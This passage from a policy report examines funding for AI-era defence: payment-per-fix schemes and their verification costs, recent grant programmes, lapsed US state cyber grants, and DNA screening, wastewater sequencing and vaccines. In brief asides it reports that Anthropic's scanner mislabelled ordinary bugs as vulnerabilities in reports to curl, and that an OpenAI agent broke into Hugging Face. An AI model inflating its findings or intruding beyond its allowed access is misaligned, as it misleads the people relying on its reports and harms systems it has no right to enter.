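The commitment is less of a bargain for the sponsor than it looks in that last case, because the price of success has to make up for the risk of failure. Suppose the sponsor instead gave a $4 million grant and then paid $200 per fix. It would pay $6 million in total for 10,000 fixes, and lose $4 million if the tool failed. If the tool has an even chance of reaching 10,000 machines and otherwise fails completely, the grant arrangement and the commitment each cost the sponsor $5 million on average. At worse odds the commitment would cost the sponsor less, but the developer would expect to lose money and should refuse to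 take part.

The commitment still has advantages. The developer probably knows more than the sponsor about whether the tool will work, and has a strong reason to give up early if the first prototype is hopeless. A team funded by a grant may instead have a reason to keep going.

If two identical developers shared the 10,000 fixes equally, each would just break even. If three did, each would lose about $1.3 million, so developers could all stay out for fear of a third entrant. The vaccine commitment reduced this problem by tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it had promised. A sponsor of software fixes could similarly reserve a number of installations for each developer, as long as it cancelled the reservation of any developer that was making no progress.

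The example also assumes that installation is cheap. If a water company's staff need ten hours to install a fix safely, at $50 an hour, each fix costs another $500. If the developer pays that, it earns only $300 per fix and has to install more than 13,000 to break even. That is above the limit, so no sensible developer would join. The sponsor would have to raise the price or pay the utility separately. Paying utilities and hospitals directly seems better, since they are short of staff.

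### Cheating, and the cost of catching it

A developer paid for each fix has reason to look for the easiest ones. It could install an update on 10,000 identical office computers that would have updated themselves overnight, and leave the computers at a pumping station unpatched. It could split one repair into five small patches and claim five payments. It could also report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's scanner did this in most of its reports to curl, even though nobody was paying for each report.

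Developers could also commit outright fraud. A developer could plant a flaw in an open-source project under a false name and later charge for removing it. It could also pay a utility $300 to confirm an installation that never happened, and the developer and the utility would both profit at the sponsor's expense.

The sponsor can prevent some of this in the contract. It could pay only for fixes to named types of equipment, pay only once per machine for each update, and exclude machines that update automatically. It could also hold back half the money for six months, in case the patch fails or the utility removes it. Each condition makes cheating harder but also makes the scheme less attractive to honest developers.

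Checking a patch is fairly cheap because many machines can use the same one. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers checked 110 patches in two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes each. If the 10,000 installations involved 500 different patches and a reviewer cost $100 an hour, the reviews would cost less than $40,000. Real patches would take longer because those reviewers already knew what was wrong with each program, but even ten times as much would be affordable.

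Checking installations costs much more than reviewing patches. If a visit to a hospital or pumping station cost $1,500, visiting all 10,000 machines would cost $15 million, 50 per cent more than the $10 million in rewards. If the sponsor instead paid $50 for a remote check of each machine and visited a random 5 per cent, it would spend $500,000 on remote checks and $750,000 on visits. With the patch reviews, verification would then add about 13 per cent to the cost of the rewards.

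Random visits deter fraud only if the penalty is large. A false claim that gets past the remote check earns $1,000 in 19 cases out of 20, so the penalty in the remaining case has to exceed $19,000 to make cheating unprofitable. The sponsor shouldn't charge that penalty for honest mistakes. About a fifth of the patches that Trail of Bits submitted in the final were wrong, according to Zhang and colleagues. At that error rate, a developer that never cheated would lose an average of $190 per fix to penalties, almost a quarter of its margin. A developer that submits a bad patch should lose its payment and have to replace the patch, but the sponsor should reserve the heavy penalty for installations that never took place.

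The hardest thing to verify is whether a fix was worth $1,000. A sponsor could pay only for fixes to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, such as those in CISA's public catalogue. This would rule out trivial bugs and most planted flaws, but it would also exclude every flaw that an AI tool finds before an attacker does. The AI Cyber Challenge set out to produce that kind of early protection.

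## What have philanthropic and government grants paid for since 2023?

A grant avoids much of this checking because the funder pays for work and doesn't have to count installed fixes. But the funder has spent the money even if the work protects nobody. The table lists the main programmes since 2023, along with an older US programme that has run out of new money. The OpenAI Foundation is the charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

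| Programme | Date | Sum | Form | Purpose | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega | 2023 | Over $2.8 million, paid | Cash | Security of major open-source projects | Ten grants to eight organisations |
| Alpha-Omega | 2025 | Over $7 million, paid | Cash | Security engineers, audits, package registries | Fixes and features in released software |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | March 2026 | $12.5 million, promised | Cash | Helping maintainers use AI to find and fix flaws | Targets only at launch |
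| OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program | From 2023 | $1 million fund at launch | Cash and credits | Defensive research and tools | 28 projects funded by March 2025 |
| OpenAI cyber credits | February 2026 | $10 million, promised | Credits | Finding and fixing flaws | Four early recipients named |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | June 2026 | Over $130 million, not yet final | Grants | Biology, cyber, model safety, young people | No recipients in its news headlines by 5 November |
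| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September 2026 | $1 billion, promised | Subsidised access, training, support | Utilities, local governments, small banks and others | None at launch |
| UK AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety | From 2024 | £4 million first phase | Cash | Research on protecting infrastructure from AI risks | 20 projects chosen |
| ARPA-H, UPGRADE | From 2024 | Up to $43 million, committed | Milestone payments | Patching hospital equipment | None on the programme page |
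| US State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program | From 2021 | $1 billion | Cash | State and local cyber defence | Officials report better coordination |

### Why the sums can't be added

The table's total of about $2.2 billion is a poor measure of grant spending since 2023, because about nine-tenths of it comes from two $1 billion programmes. One offers access to software, and the other began before 2023.

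Credits are the biggest problem because their stated value can differ from both what they cost the company and what they are worth to the recipient. Suppose a company gives a hospital $1 million of credits at its normal prices. If running the models costs 40 per cent of that, the gift costs the company $400,000. If the hospital would have paid only $100,000 for the same access, the credits are worth about $100,000 to it. With $1 million in cash, the hospital could hire five engineers for a year at $200,000 each.

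OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes its $1 billion in one place as subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access alone. The company hopes defenders will use the full amount within six months. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak, OpenAI's service for approved cyber defenders. If another 2,000 shared the $1 billion equally, each would have to use $500,000 in those six months. A small water company would struggle to use that much, so either OpenAI will have to reach a large number of small organisations or larger ones will use most of the money.

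Promised money may also shrink or arrive late. Pennic (2024) reported in *US Government Invests $50M in Automating Hospital Cybersecurity Defense* that ARPA-H had pledged more than $50 million for UPGRADE. When ARPA-H named the teams in *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*, it initially committed up to $43 million, depending on whether they met their milestones. In June 2026, Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants and would announce them soon. On 5 November, none of the ten headlines on the foundation's news page announced the recipients. The grants also cover biology, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, and Zaremba doesn't say how much is for cyber defence.

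Some grants appear in more than one funder's accounts. Alpha-Omega is associated with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and both report more than 60 audits in 2025, probably the same ones. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $5.8 million invested in 14 projects, while Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* lists more than $7 million in total.

OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has awarded £27 million to 60 research projects (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Adding OpenAI's giving to the British government's would count that £5.6 million twice. Most of the project's money probably shouldn't count as funding for defensive tools, because alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and few of its results will be such tools.

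It is also unclear how much of other funders' spending to include. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute and the British research agency ARIA pay for AI safety work, but only some of it could lead to a defensive tool. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funds the maintenance of open-source software, whether or not it involves AI. Entrepreneur First has run a def/acc programme for company founders, but as an investor, it hopes to get its money back.

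### Papers, prototypes and working software

Grants can pay for research papers, prototypes, maintained tools, or deployment on the machines that need protection. Only deployment protects anyone directly, although it may depend on the other three.

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program has mostly paid for research and prototypes. Anyone with a defensive project could apply. OpenAI offered awards in steps of $10,000, in cash or credits, and strongly preferred practical uses. By March 2025 it had reviewed more than 1,000 applications and funded 28 projects, or fewer than 3 per cent, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI hasn't explained in its progress reports how it chose among the applicants or how many strong projects it turned away, so the high rejection rate alone isn't good evidence of a funding gap.

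OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the projects. Five were at universities, including a Boston University project on using AI models to find and repair flaws and a University of California, Santa Cruz project on software agents that respond to intruders. The company Coguard was using AI to find badly configured software. Mithril Security published a proof of concept for sending data to an AI provider without exposing it to the provider's staff. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro created a workshop and free tools for investigators and journalists.

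Three of the eight projects dealt with the security of AI systems or of the data people send them. This work is useful, but it doesn't fix security weaknesses in infrastructure such as pumping stations. OpenAI doesn't report user numbers for any of the eight, so we can't tell whether any became a tool that defenders rely on.

UPGRADE aims to get defences installed, and its plan includes the steps that the AI Cyber Challenge left out. Andrew Carney, who ran that contest, also manages UPGRADE. ARPA-H chose ten teams to work in four areas: a platform for managing fixes, "digital twins" of hospital equipment, automatic detection of flaws, and automatic development of defences. Northeastern University is building twins of devices across a whole hospital so that staff can see what a patch would disrupt before they install it. Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical equipment, is working on a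 system to help hospitals plan and install updates. Georgia Tech will imitate many types of device in software and automate the testing of fixes.

ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme aims to secure hospital equipment in days instead of months. Its $43 million for ten teams averages $4.3 million each, enough for several years of engineering. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE* page lists no results, so there is no evidence yet that the programme has shortened the wait for a patch at any hospital.

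Alpha-Omega has the best record of producing software that people use. It works with the open-source projects it considers most important, rather than looking for the most original proposal, and much of its money pays people to keep working on those projects. In 2025 it spent more than $3.5 million on security engineers at large open-source foundations, $1.75 million on package registries (sites where programmers download code), and $1.25 million on audits.

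One recipient is the OpenJS Foundation, which uses the money partly for the security of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript on servers. Its *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026) reports two security releases between December 2025 and March 2026 that together fixed 17 flaws. Anyone running a supported version could install them. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the new $12.5 million, an Amazon security director credits earlier grants with helping the Rust Foundation introduce Trusted Publishing. This lets programmers release packages without keeping a long-lived password that a thief could steal. Amazon is a donor, but outsiders can check these features for themselves.

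Other work is still at the prototype stage. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes a tool for making Apache's software releases more trustworthy. Six project committees, its prospective users, were testing it internally. Most of OpenAI's published examples include no evidence that prospective users have tried a prototype.

The audits cost about $21,000 each. OpenSSF's annual report counts 52 vulnerabilities fixed in 2025, and if all of them came from these audits, each fix cost about $24,000. DARPA later paid its finalists $10,000 per vulnerability, but prizes had already funded their working systems. An audit can also leave a project with better tests, so counting only fixes understates its value.

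Very little of this funding paid for AI tools. Most of Alpha-Omega's 2025 money went to engineers' time and ordinary security work, which is one reason it produced results people could use immediately. The new $12.5 million is meant for AI, and its first measurable target is to help at least 10,000 important projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers have the same capabilities. Even if all the money went to that target, each project would get an average of at most $1,250.

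### Cuts to state and local defence

While these programmes were growing, the US government let its main fund for local cyber defence shrink. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 with $1 billion. States must pass at least 80 per cent of their grants on to local services (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026), and many used the money to run shared defences for towns as well as state agencies. State officials have testified that the programme improved coordination and readiness, though they have reason to praise it because their states receive the money.

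The programme's legal authority expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until 30 January 2026 and without money for new grants, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). It then lapsed again during a partial government shutdown, MeriTalk reported. Later accounts conflict on whether Congress renewed it again. Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program’s renewal* (2026) said in May that Congress had extended the authority through September, while SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance* said in September that it had expired a year earlier and never been renewed. The accounts may conflict partly because Congress can extend a programme's authority without funding it.

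The House voted in November 2025 to renew the programme for ten years, but the matching Senate bill proposed only one year. Federal News Network's list of the cyber measures in the September 2026 stopgap law didn't include the grants. Technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

State and local associations want $300 million a year, at least $240 million of which would go to local services. An equal split of $240 million among the roughly 90,000 US local governments would give each about $2,700, less than two weeks' pay for a specialist earning $100,000 a year. Spending the money on shared services would achieve much more.

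The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends warnings to public bodies and helps them respond to attacks, has also lost part of its federal funding. A sister centre for election offices used to be free, but after federal cuts in March 2025 it could offer only limited services to paying members, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026). Congress voted more than $39.6 million for election security in April 2026. In September, two senior Democrats complained that the administration hadn't distributed the money, and the Department of Homeland Security didn't immediately answer NPR's questions.

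Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that state and local governments can use federal cybersecurity grants to join MS-ISAC. This helps governments that still have grant money, but not those waiting for new grants. OpenAI has also started a pilot with MS-ISAC that offers access to Daybreak, training and hands-on help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many organisations are in the first group. The pilot may help participating towns a great deal, but a temporary subsidy for AI models doesn't replace a permanent budget for staff and warnings.

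### Moulange's case for a delivery plan

Moulange judges a tool by whether it helps its intended users, and he thinks funders of defensive acceleration usually stop too early. He divides the work into three steps. The funder first picks an important area and looks for technologies there that favour defence. It then develops those sooner or further than technologies that favour attack. Finally, it has to "execute for uplift", which means planning how defenders will use the tool before the tool exists, then carrying out the plan.

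He takes his priority for the first step from the British government's Strategic Defence Review, which calls chemical and biological defence urgent and essential. He wants funders in the last step to confirm that the intended users want the tool and to give them early prototypes. Their complaints improve the tool, and they learn to use it before they need it. Funders then measure whether the users do their jobs better.

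Moulange also wants defenders to get new AI models before other people. He knows pandemic preparedness scientists who have had no special access from any of the large AI companies, and academics who went months without the better models because they were on free accounts. Slow government computer systems and procurement rules add to the delay. Daybreak responds to a similar complaint in cyber defence, though access is only part of his third step.

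By this standard, UPGRADE has a better plan than Alpha-Omega, though Alpha-Omega has better results. OpenAI's early grants had a broad list of topics, but its reports on them describe few intended users. Any funder could use a simple version of the third step by holding back half of a grant until a named hospital or utility agrees to test the tool, and paying that organization for its staff's time.

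Choosing priorities is harder to defend. Moulange acknowledges the objection that central planning is difficult but sets it aside, along with the problem of turning a prototype into a product that many people can use. A funder that backs only its chosen areas will miss some good ideas outside them. It could reduce that risk by keeping part of its budget for open applications, as long as it asks those applicants the same questions about users.

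Moulange prefers start-ups where possible because a company gets paid only when a customer finds its product useful. That argument works well for a grid monitor but badly for an audit of a free software library, because the people who benefit won't pay for the audit however useful it is. He acknowledges that much defensive work has no market price to guide it. His checks on users matter most for that work, because no one can spot a mistake by looking at sales.

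### Would somebody else have paid?

Grants can displace private money. In the earlier example, a cloud company with $300,000 at stake would have bought a $200,000 audit of the shared library. If a charity pays first, the library gets the same audit and the cloud company keeps its money. If the company had only a 30 per cent chance of paying, the grant adds an average of 0.7 audits.

ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme may be open to this objection. Device makers must now supply patches for new products by law, so public money could pay for work they would have to do anyway. But the law doesn't cover most older machines, and no manufacturer has much reason to build a system that also manages its competitors' equipment. The money is least likely to displace private spending if it goes to older machines and systems that work across manufacturers.

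Alpha-Omega is less exposed because most of its money is already private. Its donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all depend on open-source software, so it resembles the club of users that economists expect to be hard to sustain. Donors could still cut the engineering help they give projects directly. Alpha-Omega could check for this by asking them to report that help before and after each grant.

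A matching requirement, which makes the recipient contribute some of its own money, also discourages displacement. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program's matching requirement drew criticism. A poor town may have to turn down a grant because it can't meet a requirement that a rich city could meet easily, even though the town probably had no private money to displace.

### Small grants and upkeep

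The UK's Systemic Safety Grants offered up to £200,000 per project, for 12 months according to C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* puts the first phase at £4 million, enough for 20 grants at the maximum amount, and the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 projects. A team can build a prototype in a year, but a tool that defends against changing attacks needs work for as long as people use it.

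Suppose a tool costs £200,000 to build and £50,000 a year to maintain. Building it and maintaining it for five years would cost £450,000. With £4 million, a funder could build 20 such tools with no money left for maintenance, or build eight and maintain them for five years.

Starting with 20 projects is still reasonable if the funder doesn't know which eight to choose. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* described the awards as exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and promised to invite bids for larger projects later. The government planned to spend £8.5 million in all. This approach relies on a later round that may never come. A funder could instead set aside money for upkeep at the start and award it to whichever prototypes had real users after a year.

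### Donors who sell the models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the donors of the $12.5 million that will help maintainers handle reports from AI tools, and they also sell models that can produce those reports. An Amazon manager said in the same announcement that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". If that is right, these companies gain customers both when people use models to produce reports and when maintainers use them to handle the reports.

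Many people would say that companies that add to maintainers' work ought to pay for it, and an AI company's donation can fund an engineer's salary as well as anyone else's. The conflict of interest matters more if the donor can steer the work towards its own products, or if the recipient becomes reluctant to criticise the donor. Alpha-Omega has some separation from its donors because several competing companies fund it and a separate organisation manages the grants, though it would still struggle if the companies all lost interest.

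Credits tie the recipient much more closely to the donor. In February 2026, OpenAI turned its programme towards "large-scale deployment of our models", with $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. SecurityBrief Asia names Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as early recipients. All four work on software security, so the credits may well pay for useful defence. But a team that builds its tool around one company's model may have to pay that company's prices once the credits run out. It also can't use the credits to test whether another company's cheaper model would do the same job.

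OpenAI had another reason to be generous in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the company had faced more scrutiny since one of its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The help could still be useful to hospitals. Errol Weiss of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential capabilities to organisations that most need them. He was describing the programme's potential, and hospitals will be able to judge it better once they know what the tools cost without the subsidy.

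The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is financial. It held roughly $130 billion of OpenAI equity in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Digital Health Insights quotes its chair, Bret Taylor, as saying that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can give away. This benefits grantees, but it also gives the Foundation a stake in the sales of a company whose products some grantees may need to criticise or compete with.

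OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 non-profit organisations, which can choose any AI tool or none. If the Foundation's resilience grants come on the same terms, a water association could spend its award on a monitoring tool from a company other than OpenAI, or on a technician.

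## Does the same gap appear in biological defence?

Most of the evidence so far comes from software and the organisations that run it. If shared benefits and slow adoption explain the shortage of protection there, they should have similar effects in biology, where the products, buyers and regulators differ. Three kinds of tool allow a comparison.

| Tool | Who pays | Who benefits | Who has to adopt it |
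|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Everyone an engineered disease could reach | Most suppliers in every large market |
| Sequencing of wastewater | Public health agencies and charities | Mainly places the disease hasn't reached | Enough cities and airports to catch an outbreak early |
| AI-assisted design of vaccines and drugs | Governments, charities and drug companies | Patients, and people they would have infected | Drug developers, then regulators, health services and the public |

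### Why some DNA suppliers don't screen

Screening takes up a supplier's staff time, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that rivals who skip the checks may win the order. Those rivals have little to fear because, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out, there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker.

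Estimates of how widely suppliers screen orders seem to contradict each other. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have agreed to screen, have about 80 per cent of the world market. It infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, or under 10 per cent, have screening that outsiders can identify.

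Both figures can be right if most large companies screen and most small ones don't. The count of 69 misses companies that screen without advertising it. The one-in-five estimate treats a share of sales as a share of orders and assumes that nobody outside the consortium screens. The real share of unscreened orders could be well above or below a fifth.

IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that DNA screening can work even if some suppliers are careless, whereas in Varian's weakest-link case one careless supplier would undo everyone else's work. If a bad actor can't tell which companies screen, every order risks a refusal and a report to the police. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. In IFP's model of DNA orders, raising coverage from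 10 to 20 per cent of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP therefore aims for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030.

The consortium's 80 per cent market share doesn't meet that target, because the target counts companies rather than sales. IFP estimates that roughly 200 suppliers make gene-length DNA. Even if all 69 companies with visible screening were among them, they would make up only about a third.

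IFP's argument is a good reason to value coverage below 100 per cent, but it depends on bad actors not knowing which suppliers screen. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, want public certification, partly so that careful suppliers can use it to win customers. They also think every supplier has to screen, because bad actors will look for one that doesn't. Certification gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen but reveals more about which ones do. LoJack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars, shows the risk of relying on hidden protection alone. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car owners who bought it received less than a tenth of its total benefit, so too few people bought it.

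According to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), screening also misses some dangerous orders and will need regular updates as technology advances.

### What free screening tools changed

Suppliers can now check sequences without buying software. SecureDNA, a Swiss non-profit, offers a free screening service. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, provides an open-source program called the Common Mechanism, which suppliers can run on their own computers. IBBIS developed it with experts from four continents, partly to help suppliers that have no biosecurity staff and face several overlapping sets of guidance.

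IFP thinks that, with free sequence checkers available, no supplier in 2026 can credibly claim that checking sequences is too expensive or technically impossible. Checking customers now costs more, and can mean looking up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which these checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. At those rates, a supplier with 5,000 new customers a year would spend about $5,900 instead of $70,200. An AI tool for customer checks therefore looks like a better investment than another free sequence checker.

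Even so, few suppliers visibly screen. The free security course for water utilities had a similar problem, mostly because the utilities lacked staff. A DNA supplier, by contrast, may have the staff but still gain nothing from screening. A free tool lowers the supplier's costs but doesn't increase its share of the benefit.

Suppliers also can't always tell which orders to refuse. Beal and Alexanian describe a test in which an industry group tried to classify a set of sequences as harmless or potentially dangerous. The group agreed on 76.4 per cent, disagreed on 5.1 per cent, and considered the remaining 18.5 per cent too poorly studied to classify. A supplier may lose honest customers if it refuses unclear orders, and may be fined for filling them if a regulator later disagrees with its decision. Even careful companies therefore have a reason to oppose strict enforcement.

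Beal and Alexanian propose a shared standard with a "disputed" category, so that inspectors would test suppliers only on sequences where experts agree. Their work identifies the decisions that suppliers can't make with confidence, so it is better evidence that missing standards hold defenders back than the general complaints about AI tools in hospitals.

The field is also very small. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. None of them works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory. Monrad and colleagues, who fund such work at the charity Sentinel Bio, said in November that they still knew of nobody working full-time on this. IFP wants five times as many people in the field. At $200,000 each, another 200 would cost $40 million a year, which is small compared with the sums promised for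 cyber defence. Finding and training them would still take time.

### US, UK and EU rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy for federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised.

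The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the new rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded buyers are outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that also serve federally funded buyers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to start. A Senate bill would close this gap by directing the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish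 Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bipartisan bill, and NTI hopes Congress will combine the two early in its next term.

Support for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as American DNA manufacturers. Manufacturers that already screen would gain if their rivals had to bear the same cost. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that such rules could favour large companies, which can comply more easily. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds this worry largely unpersuasive, because the market is fragmented and cheap screening tools are available. That seems right for sequence checks, but small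 suppliers will still need an affordable way to check customers.

Enforcement may run short of money. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both software and suppliers, but under the policy these duties depend on available funding. Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in little time and no certainty of funding, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

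In Britain, guidance published in October 2024 asks suppliers to screen, but compliance is voluntary. IFP cites research estimating that compulsory screening there would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. This implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody can observe.

The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

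National rules can affect suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. That is only one company, but the free tools had been available without a similar incentive to adopt them.

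### Reading a city's sewage

Wastewater monitoring looks for diseases already spreading through a population. Most programmes test sewage for particular viruses, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a large sample of all the genetic fragments in the sewage. Software sets aside the familiar ones, most of them from bacteria, and searches the rest for fragments that resemble a dangerous virus or are rapidly becoming more common from week to week.

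Detecting a rare virus takes a lot of sequencing. Suppose a new virus contributes one in every 10 million genetic fragments when 1 per cent of a city is infected, and the software needs 100 of the virus's fragments to raise an alarm. A laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to detect the virus at that stage, and two billion to detect it when 0.5 per cent of the city was infected. If infections double every five days, doubling the sequencing brings the alarm forward by only five days, and bringing it forward by 20 days would take 16 times as much sequencing.

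The extra days of warning help other cities more than the city that pays for the sequencing, where the disease is already spreading. A city that considers only its own residents will therefore do too little sequencing, just as one user of a shared software library will buy too few audits. But adoption is much easier than with software patches, because one sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people without any of them doing anything, and a network can give useful warning without including every town.

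Sequencing for unknown pathogens has depended partly on charity. Philanthropic money supported the early work of the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US project that sequences wastewater, because the project had few paying customers. The US government's main wastewater programme cost about $125 million in 2025, and the White House proposed reducing that to about $25 million in 2026. Most of that programme tests for known diseases, so these figures don't measure spending on the search for new ones, but they show how much the network that collects the samples depends on a single budget decision. Sampling has to continue through years in which it finds nothing new, when it is easiest to cut.

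### Faster design, slow trials

AI can help researchers choose which part of a virus a vaccine should imitate, or design a protein that blocks the virus. However, design was already the quickest step in making the first Covid vaccines. Moderna and US government scientists settled on their vaccine's sequence in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the 340 days between then and the vaccine's authorisation by US regulators, so an instant design would have saved about two days.

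AI could save more time if developers used it before an outbreak. In 2022, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, promised up to $4.8 million to a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC to design a vaccine with AI against a whole group of coronaviruses, including ones that haven't yet infected people. If such a vaccine has already passed early trials when a new virus appears, developers will have less left to do.

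Design also costs little compared with the work that follows. CEPI committed up to $210 million, about 44 times as much, to SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine that University of Washington researchers had designed with protein-modelling software. South Korea approved it in June 2022. The design worked, but the vaccine arrived too late to protect many people. Other vaccines were already widely available, and demand was so low that the manufacturer stopped production within months.

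US support for mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to make, fell sharply in 2025. These vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, so a factory can switch to a new design without changing most of its process. In August the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines didn't protect well against infections such as Covid and flu, though many scientists replied that they had greatly reduced severe illness and death. Some of the projects were proposals that the department hadn't yet funded, so the amount withdrawn from work in progress was smaller than the announced total. The department allowed a few late-stage contracts to finish.

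In May 2025 the US government had separately cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna, mostly for pandemic flu vaccines. In December, CEPI stepped in to fund part of that work, with up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In return, Moderna agreed to reserve a fifth of its production for poorer countries if a flu pandemic began. CEPI's contribution was about 9 per cent of the cancelled award, enough to continue one important trial but not to replace government funding.

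A company can't sell many doses of a vaccine for a disease that hasn't started spreading, so developing one depends heavily on governments. Purchase commitments can help once a vaccine is nearly finished, but someone still has to pay for the early trials.

### Which parts of the software account carry over

Of the arguments in this report, the one about shared benefits applies best to biological defence. DNA suppliers, cities that sequence their sewage and makers of pandemic vaccines all protect people who don't pay them. The evidence is strongest for DNA screening, where suppliers that already screen have asked governments to make their competitors do the same.

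The adoption gap appears in biology too, but its size depends on how many people have to act. Screening software is as easy to copy as a software patch, but only several hundred companies need to run it, while owners may have to install a patch on millions of machines. Governments can therefore achieve more with a mandate in biology than with one aimed at 50,000 water systems.

Vaccines are slower at both stages because a factory has to make every dose and a health worker has to give it to someone willing to take it. IFP calls the Covid vaccine rollout the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

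The shortage of maintainers' time has no close equivalent in vaccine development. A maintainer with more help can clear a backlog sooner, but a trial has to wait for volunteers to develop immunity and for side effects to appear. Funders can still shorten the total time by paying for factories before the trials end, as the US government did in 2020, if they accept that some of those factories will make a vaccine that fails.

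## Will general models supply the defence without dedicated funding?

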